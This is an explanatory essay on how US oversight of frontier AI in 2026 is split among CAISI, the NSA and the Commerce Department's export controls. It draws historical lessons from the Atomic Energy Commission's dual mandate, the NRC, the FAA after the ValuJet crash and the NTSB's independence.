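# Which government agencies oversee frontier AI, and how the choice affects safety

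## How a government agency gets authority over a technology

A US government agency can regulate a technology only if Congress or, within narrower limits, the president has given it the legal authority to do so. An agency's jurisdiction is the firms, products or activities that this authority covers, and its mandate is the goals that a law or order requires it to pursue. Both are in dispute for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because the federal government has divided oversight of them among bodies with different missions.

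By the summer of 2026, three federal offices shared authority over frontier AI. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examined models that companies submitted voluntarily. (It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.) Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decided which models counted as dangerous, designating them "covered frontier models" based on their advanced cyber capabilities. The power to stop a release belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. On June 12, the department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). In October,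 President Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The office with the test results had no power to stop a model. Another office did, under an export law. Nobody planned this arrangement as a whole. Each office's authority has its own legal origin, which explains much of what that office can do.

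### Statutes, orders, old laws and budgets

A statute is the firmest source of an agency's authority over a technology. The Constitution does not set up administrative agencies, but the Supreme Court has generally accepted that Congress may create them, design their structure and, within limits, decide how their officers are appointed and removed (Garvey and Stiff, *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*, 2023). Congress can also take authority back. Only a statute can create a new duty for private companies and attach a penalty for breaking it. Passing a statute is slow, because a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs the president's signature, and at each step somebody with a stake in the old arrangement can block it. Statutes also tend to be broad, which gives agencies some discretion over what the statutes cover.

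An executive order is quicker than legislation because a president can sign one without a vote, and it binds the executive branch at once. But the power to issue it must come from either Article II of the Constitution or a delegation from Congress (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). The usual test of that power comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the 1952 Supreme Court case that overturned President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Under this test, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against what Congress wants.

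An executive order cannot create penalties that Congress has not authorized. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the president could respond to people using AI to break into computers only by telling the attorney general to prioritize existing crimes such as computer intrusion and wire fraud. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. A later order, issued on September 29, 2026, told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", but Dickey noted in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions did not change.

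Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

Still, an order can have more force in practice than its text suggests. The June order made participation in the administration's review framework voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system. Companies that have seen the Commerce Department shut off a competitor's model have a clear reason to participate.

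Presidents can also reassign functions that Congress gave to the presidency, and department heads can often move duties between offices, but these changes must fit existing statutes, according to *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. Informal changes are harder to identify. Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that politics would influence the center's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it prominence and money.

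The third route is to stretch an old law to cover a new product. Anthropic's case is a good example because the stretch is visible at each step.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending certain goods and technology abroad. Under the act, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In June 2026, the department for the first time applied such a letter to all foreign nationals anywhere, including those inside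 the United States.

The legal difficulty is whether using a model remotely counts as an "export". Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a customer who types a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department's order also covered citizens of every country, although one regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China.

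The department could reply that access does leak the technology, through distillation: a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggested in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that some outputs may themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions needed to build a cyberweapon. The Harvard essay answers that the letter named the models and no particular outputs. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use of a model is an export at all. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law went that far.

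No other agency had a better claim to authority. The Treasury's sanctions office has regulated cloud services for Russia, but its statute protects "informational materials" from such regulation, and a model's answers arguably qualify.

An agency that stretches an existing law to cover a new technology can act quickly and use the penalties already in that law. A willful violation of the export-control act, for example, can bring up to 20 years in prison. But the law has no standards suited to the new product, and a court may find that the agency stretched it too far. One company sued on June 23, but Anthropic had already pulled the models within hours of receiving the order.

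Money is the fourth source, though it gives an agency capacity more than authority. Congress sets the amount and purpose of an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to spend beyond the amount or against the conditions, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*. A sentence in a spending bill can therefore prevent an agency from using a power it still has by law. The Impoundment Control Act, in turn, limits the president's ability to withhold money that Congress has granted.

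Small budgets also limit what an agency can do with its authority. CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart has. The June order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws without new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the coming fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency given a task but no added funding has to take staff from other work.

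### Why committees of Congress care which agency wins

The choice of an agency to oversee AI also determines which members of Congress will supervise that agency, because Congress does most of its work in committees. Each chamber has rules on committee jurisdiction, which set which committee handles which bills and agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, falls under the science committee in the House and the commerce committee in the Senate. Export controls fall under the House foreign affairs committee and the Senate banking committee. The NSA answers to the armed services and intelligence committees.

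Committee members defend their jurisdiction for reasons that have little to do with the merits of a given bill. A committee with jurisdiction drafts the legislation, calls the hearings and questions the officials. The industry has to persuade its chair, which helps the chair raise funds and claim credit at home. A reorganization that looks sensible on paper may shift these powers and benefits to another committee, and the committee that would lose them often gets a vote on the plan.

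Committees also influence agencies without passing laws. Fisher (2005), in *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions*, traces the practice especially to the Second World War, when the executive branch accepted committee controls in return for broad grants of authority and funds. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot veto an agency's action without passing a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) records that provisions for such vetoes survived the ruling. Agencies have a practical reason to comply with them, because they will need money from Congress again the next year.

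### Four powers that need not sit together

"Oversight" covers at least four powers: testing a product, setting rules that bind everyone who makes it, stopping a particular product, and investigating after something has gone wrong. For cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has all four. It crash-tests cars and publishes the results, writes safety standards, can order recalls, and investigates defects. In aviation, one agency certifies aircraft and a separate board investigates crashes, partly so that the investigators are free to blame the regulator.

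For frontier models, the four powers are spread across agencies, and two are mostly missing at the federal level. CAISI tests models, and the NSA assesses their cyber capabilities. BIS has shown that it can stop a model, though a court could rule against it. Congress has given no federal agency a general power to write binding safety rules for these models, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't assign anyone to investigate when one fails. In September 2026, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November, his administration had not explained how it would check on them.

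Each of these powers is weaker without the others. An agency that can test models but cannot compel access sees only what companies choose to show it. Its main way to put pressure on them is publicity, which CAISI gave up when it stopped publishing its reports in 2026. An agency that can stop products but has no rules to apply must decide case by case, and the company affected will suspect favoritism even when there is none.

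The remaining terms describe what can go wrong, or what designers try in response, once Congress or a president has handed out these powers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dual mandate | A duty both to promote an industry and to police its safety | Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and licensed the reactors |
| Turf competition | Rivalry between agencies, or their backers in Congress, over who holds a jurisdiction | Securities and futures regulators have both claimed parts of the crypto market |
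| Overlap | An activity that two agencies may regulate | A factory that makes cheese pizza and pepperoni pizza answers to two federal food regulators |
| Gap | An activity that no agency regulates | Export controls have traditionally not reached foreigners who use American software over the internet |
| Regulatory capture | An agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public | Federal employees who dealt with offshore oil companies accepted gifts from them |
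| Independent agency | A body, usually a multi-member commission, with a design that partly shields it from presidential control | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, at most three from one party |

### Agencies that do not want the job

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often care more about autonomy than about growth. By autonomy he meant a job that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few outsiders able to interfere. An executive who wants autonomy will fight hard for tasks close to the agency's core mission, but will avoid tasks that differ from it, make powerful enemies or require sharing control with another agency. Wilson disagreed with the idea that every agency wants more turf, which is roughly the basis of the economist William Niskanen's well-known 1971 theory that bureau chiefs try to maximize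 their budgets.

Wilson's best-known example is the FBI. Its longtime director, J. Edgar Hoover, kept the bureau out of narcotics investigations for decades because he thought they would expose his agents to corruption, even though they would also have brought the bureau more agents and money. The bureau didn't receive formal jurisdiction over drug crimes until 1982, ten years after his death.

One example does not settle the argument with Niskanen, and an agency can want both money and independence. An agency that rarely uses a power may lack the money to use it, but Wilson's point suggests that it may also never have wanted the power. NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency, and companies share information with it partly on that understanding. On Wilson's reasoning, its leaders might well resist a power to block models, even if it came with a much larger budget.

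For every case, from nuclear power in the 1940s to frontier AI in 2026, we can ask what decided which agency got the authority, and whether safety suffered when the same agency also had to promote the industry.

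## The Atomic Energy Commission: promoter and regulator until 1975

For twenty years the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both persuade American companies to build nuclear power plants and decide whether those plants were safe. Historians know its record unusually well because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the safety work in January 1975, hired several of them and opened the files. The NRC had some reason to prefer an unflattering account of its predecessor, but the historians wrote that it placed no restrictions on their conclusions, and they defend the AEC on quite a few points.

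### How one agency got both jobs

The debate over creating the AEC was mainly about who would control atomic energy, and safety had little to do with it. After the war, the War Department's supporters in Congress tried to pass a bill that implied military control. Atomic scientists objected and asked for longer hearings, as Mazuzan and Walker recount in *Controlling the Atom* (1984). A special Senate committee under Brien McMahon then wrote a rival bill. After months of argument, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five civilian commissioners in charge and gave the armed forces a liaison committee. It also made atomic energy a government monopoly, so private companies could not own nuclear fuel or sell nuclear power.

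Congress reversed course in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the field to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) emphasizes the fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would build a civilian industry first and damage American prestige, more than the need for electricity, which was not urgent. The act directed the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. The agency kept its nuclear weapons program, which remained its largest job.

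The AEC became the regulator mostly because it already had the expertise, and there was hardly another candidate. It owned the fuel and the laboratories, and it employed or paid most of the people who understood reactors.

At first, promoting nuclear power looked harder than regulating it. Nuclear plants cost more than coal plants, and utilities worried about accidents. The AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidize their research, and waive charges for the use of government fuel for seven years. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for plants. Democrats in Congress thought this too slow, and in 1956 they tried to make the AEC build six plants itself. The bill narrowly failed, but the commissioners, who wanted private industry to lead, now had to show results. One of them, Willard Libby, had warned in 1955 that "unnecessary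 regulation" could kill nuclear power before it got started.

### One committee for everything atomic

The AEC answered to only one committee of Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. Most agencies answer to several committees and can sometimes play them against each other. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the Joint Committee was the only joint committee that could recommend legislation, and both chambers sent it every bill on atomic energy. The law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed" about everything the agency did. By the early 1960s the committee was also authorizing the AEC's entire budget.

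Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted nuclear power to be safe, but they also wanted much more of it, and they often complained that licensing was holding the industry back. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, was the committee's most active member and alternated as chairman with Senator John Pastore. According to Walker, Holifield pressed for both growth and safety but was less willing to say which should come first when they conflicted. In effect, the committee shared the AEC's dual mandate, and no other committee in Congress had the jurisdiction to challenge that mandate.

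Still, the committee did oppose the AEC in 1956, over a planned reactor near Detroit. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the plan and concluded that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

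The AEC refused to show this report to the governor of Michigan and offered the Joint Committee a copy only if it kept the report confidential. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. In August the commissioners approved construction three to one. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

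Regulators rarely say so plainly that promotion affected a safety decision. In the AEC's defense, the permit allowed only construction, and the company had agreed to run tests and would need a second license before operating the plant. The AEC's regulatory staff was also more optimistic than the outside panel. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. The reactor eventually ran. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but no one was hurt.

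The Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether Congress should split the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. This was a serious argument for a combined agency, because the best engineers in a new field may prefer to work where people are building things. Anderson settled for smaller reforms. In 1957 Congress made the expert panel permanent, required it to publish its reports on license applications, and mandated a public hearing on every application. The AEC disliked these changes, but Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill that it badly wanted.

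### The accident study that stayed unpublished

That bill became the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, which the industry considered too little. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant unless the government provided more. The act added $500 million in public money. Before Congress voted, the Joint Committee asked the AEC how bad an accident could be, and the AEC passed the question to Brookhaven National Laboratory.

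Brookhaven's study, known as WASH-740, came out in March 1957. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The scientists put the chance of a major accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and made clear that this was an educated guess. Congress passed the bill with little debate.

In 1964, when the AEC was preparing to ask for an extension of the act, Holifield asked it to update the study. Planned reactors were now much larger. The Brookhaven team again considered the worst imaginable accident, in which the core melted, the safety systems failed and the containment building had a large hole in it. In that case, radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. An early estimate was as many as 45,000 deaths, and the team then decided not to include casualty figures. It later estimated the damage at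 $17 billion.

The AEC hoped to make these numbers less alarming by showing that a catastrophe was unlikely. A consulting firm examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation, but could say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year. The record was too short to establish a much lower limit, because even if the true chance were 1 in 500, about 5 percent of records that length would contain no catastrophes. The firm's experts thought the real risk was lower, but they did not have the data to prove it.

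Either answer was awkward for the AEC, because a frightening estimate would help opponents of new plants, including the coal industry, while a reassuring one would suggest that nuclear companies no longer needed public insurance. Officials in the AEC's reactor development division pushed for milder assumptions. Clifford Beck, the regulatory official in charge of the update, showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's association, whose chairman suggested sending Congress only a brief statement.

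One commissioner, John Palfrey, wanted to publish. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities while asking Congress to extend the insurance, which meant treating the risk as small enough for large populations to bear but too large for the companies.

The commission overruled him. In June 1965 it told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident was now less likely but that its consequences could be "substantially more" serious. The letter gave no figures and did not mention the drafts. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on the study.

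Walker considers the letter an accurate but delicate summary. The worst-case figures were easy to misread because they assumed that every safeguard had failed. But the commissioners withheld them because they thought publication could seriously slow the growth of nuclear power. An agency with only a safety mandate might have feared a panic, but it would have had less reason to protect sales.

### What the 1961 separation changed

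By then the AEC had tried to separate its two civilian jobs. Until 1961, the director of regulation, Harold Price, worked under the general manager, who also ran the development programs. That year the commissioners had Price report directly to them. In 1963 his staff moved from headquarters to a building 18 miles away. The immediate reason was a shortage of office space, but the distance also suited the AEC's wish to keep the two sides apart.

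Critics did not think this was enough, because the same five commissioners still decided both how hard to promote reactors and whether to license them. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman from 1961 to 1971, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about one-sixth of their time on regulation. Price's staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of roughly 7,000. Between 1965 and 1970 it grew by about 50 percent, while the licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent. Other offices in the AEC regarded regulation as a backwater, and Walker writes that it suited them to keep the regulatory staff isolated, small and overworked.

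The development side also kept some influence over the rules. When the regulatory staff drafted standards for building reactors near earthquake faults, it had to satisfy the reactor development division. The January 1969 draft dropped an explicit ban on building plants over active faults, although the remaining text made such a plant very unlikely. For reactors that the AEC itself owned, Price's staff could give only safety advice.

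The AEC also restricted the industry it promoted. It turned down two California plants, at Bodega Head and Malibu, because of earthquake risks. It required backup safety equipment and assumed bad conditions when it reviewed designs. In 1971 it proposed cutting plants' permitted radioactive releases by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests.

Utilities did not see the AEC as a captive regulator, and one executive called licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, mostly because the staff had too many applications to review and the designs were becoming more complicated. A duty to promote an industry therefore does not guarantee quick approvals, especially if the agency does not hire enough reviewers.

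### Emergency cooling and the missing experiments

A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must pump in more before the fuel melts. Engineers had once trusted the containment building to hold the radioactivity even if that system failed, but in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core in a large reactor might break through. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at close to full scale.

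The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose, but the project kept falling behind, partly because of weak management, a change of design and a lack of money. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC moved funds from this and other safety research on existing types of reactors to the development of breeders, despite complaints from its regulatory staff and the expert panel. This is probably the clearest case in which promotion took resources away from safety work. It is hard to say how much earlier the results would have come with full funding.

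In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests with an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency supply, steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The tests showed that the AEC's methods of predicting such an accident were unreliable, though not that actual plants would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

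Seaborg now asked the White House budget office for the first time for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors. The AEC also tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while it worked on a response. The results came at a bad time for the agency because utilities wanted faster licensing and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished its study, the AEC issued interim standards for emergency cooling that would require some plants to run at lower power. News of the tests came out anyway, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded in 1969, attacked the interim standards as vague.

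### Calvert Cliffs and a new chairman

A month later, the AEC lost a court case over its environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments instead of making its own, and its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if someone raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made a mockery of it.

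The AEC took this position partly because its reviewers could barely keep up with safety questions, but its greatest fear was that environmental reviews would delay new plants. It had behaved similarly over the warm water that plants discharged into rivers. It said that it had jurisdiction only over radiation, and the courts agreed. When members of Congress offered it authority over warm water, it opposed the bills unless the same rules covered fossil-fuel plants, because it did not want to put nuclear power at a disadvantage. This motive was more commercial than the one James Q. Wilson's theory would suggest, which is an agency's wish to avoid tasks outside its core mission.

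James Schlesinger replaced Seaborg that summer, and the commission decided not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles. The agency should act more like a referee, he said, now that the industry was approaching maturity. The law still gave the AEC the dual mandate to promote and regulate, so a later chairman could have reversed this shift toward regulation.

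### The cooling hearings

In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on the interim cooling standards, hoping to settle the question for all plants at once. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers and a group of utilities took part, opposed by a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. Ford and Kendall (1974) pointed out that the members of the hearing board were AEC employees. Both men belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which advised the coalition on technical matters, so they were not neutral.

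The most damaging testimony came from the government's own experts. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two specialists on the regulatory staff, did not think the interim standards were an adequate basis for licensing. Engineers at the national laboratories also had doubts about the computer models that companies used to predict how a core would behave. The AEC had presented the standards as technically sound, and the public now learned that some of the agency's experts disagreed.

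In December 1973 the AEC announced the final rule. It lowered the maximum temperature for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and limited how far steam could corrode them. Walker and Wellock call the revisions small but important. They don't suggest that the interim standards had been reckless. In 1975 a federal court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power over the issue, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The greater harm was to the AEC's credibility, because it had tried to settle a safety question quickly and quietly to protect licensing.

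### Did the oil crisis break up the AEC?

By 1973 many people on both sides of the nuclear debate wanted to split the AEC. Critics said it could not be trusted to regulate an industry it also promoted. Utilities wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing. Nixon wanted a single agency for research on all kinds of energy, and in June 1973 he proposed one, along with a separate commission for nuclear licensing.

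The Arab oil embargo began that October. On November 15, Holifield himself introduced the bill that became the Energy Reorganization Act, and the House passed it on December 19 by 355 votes to 25. The Senate passed its version in August 1974. The House approved the final text 372 to 1 on October 9, the Senate agreed the next day, and President Ford signed it on October 11.

Energy policy clearly helped advance the bill. Nixon hoped that a separate regulator would license plants faster, and the act's official title refers to more efficient management but not to safety. One of the strongest supporters of nuclear power in Congress sponsored it, and almost nobody voted against it. If the split had been mainly a victory for critics of the industry, the Joint Committee's members would probably have opposed it more strongly.

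The energy crisis probably explains when the split happened, but the safety controversies explain more about why Congress made the regulator separate. To develop oil substitutes, Congress could have moved the whole AEC, including its regulatory staff, into the new research agency. The disputes over cooling, radiation and the environment had made that hard to defend, and the old worry about recruiting had weakened as the industry grew.

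### The NRC and Three Mile Island

The act gave weapons, the national laboratories and reactor development to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). It moved the regulatory staff to the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. In 1977 Congress merged ERDA into the new Department of Energy, which some current bills would put in charge of evaluating AI models. Congress also abolished the Joint Committee that year and divided its work among other committees.

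The NRC began with the AEC's staff, most of its rules and all of its licensed plants. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The emergency cooling system came on as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, very little radioactivity escaped, and studies of the local population over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

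President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1979, Kemeny's commission reported that the NRC had been so occupied with licensing new plants that it had neglected the safety of those already running. It also saw signs that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived. It concluded that the NRC, as then organized, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety, and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

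Kemeny's verdict is evidence against the idea that separation alone makes a regulator strict. Four years after the split, the NRC had a clear safety mandate but still had serious gaps in its oversight. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. However, the accident doesn't cleanly test either arrangement, because the AEC approved the plant's construction in 1969 and the NRC licensed it to operate in 1978.

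The NRC then paused new operating licenses, tightened operator training, put at least two resident inspectors at each plant and set up an office to study operating experience. It had the authority to impose these changes on the industry and no duty to promote nuclear power. The stricter rules did not stop plants that were already well into construction, and the NRC granted full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors in the nine years from August 1980.

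### The complaint that a safety regulator blocks reactors

Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of 1978, and over time supporters of nuclear power came to blame the NRC for much of the industry's decline. They argue that a regulator with only a safety mandate will tend to ask for one more study, because everyone blames it if a reactor it approved has an accident, while hardly anyone notices if a good design never gets built, although people may breathe more coal smoke as a result. The NRC also bills applicants by the hour for its reviews, which is hard on small companies with new designs.

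Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, makes this case by comparing reactor counts. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors that the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

This comparison overstates what the change of agency did. Electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose after 1973, while the AEC was still in charge, and orders had dried up before Three Mile Island. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large new reactors, but utilities finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, so a missing license was not what finally stopped the other twelve. But some of the high cost of building comes from safety requirements, so the NRC is partly responsible for projects that utilities abandoned after approval. The evidence partly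 supports the complaint but doesn't show how many more reactors utilities would have built under a friendlier regulator.

Congress accepted enough of the argument to pass the ADVANCE Act in 2024, by 393 to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The act lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to commit to regulating efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commissioners must therefore treat delay as a harm, but the NRC is still not a promoter as the AEC was, because it has no money to subsidize reactors and no target for building them.

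The 2025 order went further, setting an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and requiring a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, which left the others with less protection from the White House than the agency's design was meant to provide. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

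The NRC then proposed a 553-page plan to rewrite licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and in September it proposed cutting requirements it considered outdated for both existing plants and new applicants. On October 30 it finalized new procedures for contested license hearings, which should settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, according to Newsroom America. A hearing like the one on emergency cooling would have had to end much sooner under that schedule.

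Another October rule partly reconnects the promotion and regulation of nuclear power, which Congress separated in 1974. It lets companies support a commercial application with test data and analyses from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has authorized. The NRC presents this as a way to make reviews more efficient, and repeating sound tests would waste time. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration and commercial reactors that could affect safety. But the Energy Department is also the government's main promoter of nuclear power, so the rule's effect on safety will depend on whether NRC reviewers are willing to question the department's evidence and have time to do so.

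In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had objected to the Detroit breeder. The committee will now concentrate on new kinds of reactors and other significant safety questions, a change its chairman supports, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The Detroit plant would still have qualified for review as a novel design, but a familiar design at a difficult site might not unless someone at the NRC recognizes the problem first.

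## Aviation and offshore drilling: two ways of removing a promotional role

Congress ended the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate by splitting the agency, but there are other ways to remove a regulator's promotional role. In 1996 Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) intact and rewrote the parts of its statute that told it to promote air travel. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department split its offshore drilling agency into three without any change in the law. It recombined two of the three in July 2026.

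### The FAA's duty to promote air commerce

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created the FAA after several midair collisions, including one over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people. The agency would control the airspace, write safety rules and certify aircraft. The act also listed "the promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics" among the goals the FAA's administrator had to consider. Congress had used similar language since the 1920s, when airlines were small and often lost money. Safety usually helps promote aviation, because people avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The two goals conflict mainly when a safety measure is expensive and the accident it would prevent is rare.

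On May 11, 1996, a DC-9 flown by the low-cost airline ValuJet caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had shipped old oxygen generators without their safety caps, and they started a fire in a cargo hold that had no smoke detector or extinguisher. In 1988, after an earlier cargo fire, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had asked the FAA to require both. The FAA declined in 1993, partly because it thought the costs exceeded the benefits.

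The FAA had also received warnings about ValuJet, which had grown from two planes to about fifty in under three years. In February 1996 an FAA office recommended that the agency consider recertifying the airline, but ValuJet kept flying. In April the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent, published a report celebrating the growth of low-cost airlines. After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña assured the public that ValuJet was safe. Five weeks later, under FAA pressure, the airline stopped flying.

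Peña then asked Congress to make safety the FAA's primary mission, and in October Congress passed a provision titled "Elimination of dual mandate". It made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce and deleted the word "promoting" from the agency's list of goals, but kept the next words, "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics". The House and Senate negotiators said they wanted to address a public perception that the agency had a conflict, and did not intend to change the FAA's organization or functions.

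It is hard to show that the old wording caused the FAA's mistakes. Presidents of both parties have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, so a regulator with no promotional duty might also have rejected the smoke detectors. In 1998 the FAA did require detectors and extinguishers in those cargo holds, but probably more because of the crash than because of the amendment.

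The FAA later regained some promotional duties. In 2018 Congress told it to "vigorously defend" approvals of American aerospace products abroad. The agency's space office also has a legal duty to promote commercial launches while protecting the public from their risks.

### Why the crash investigator left the Transportation Department

The NTSB blamed the FAA for the ValuJet crash, along with the airline and its contractor. It could do so comfortably because it was no longer part of the Transportation Department, to which the FAA belonged. When the board opened in 1967, it was inside that department and depended on it for money and administrative support.

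Failures of the DC-10 airliner's cargo door showed why an investigator needs some distance from the regulator. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but the head of the FAA didn't order them and instead accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to fix the planes through voluntary service bulletins. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

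Congress made the NTSB fully independent in the Transportation Safety Act of 1974, which took effect the next year. Congress explained in the act that the board must reach conclusions that may be critical of other agencies and their officials, and that no agency can do this properly unless it is separate from all of them. The board has five members, at most three from one party, and sends its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time.

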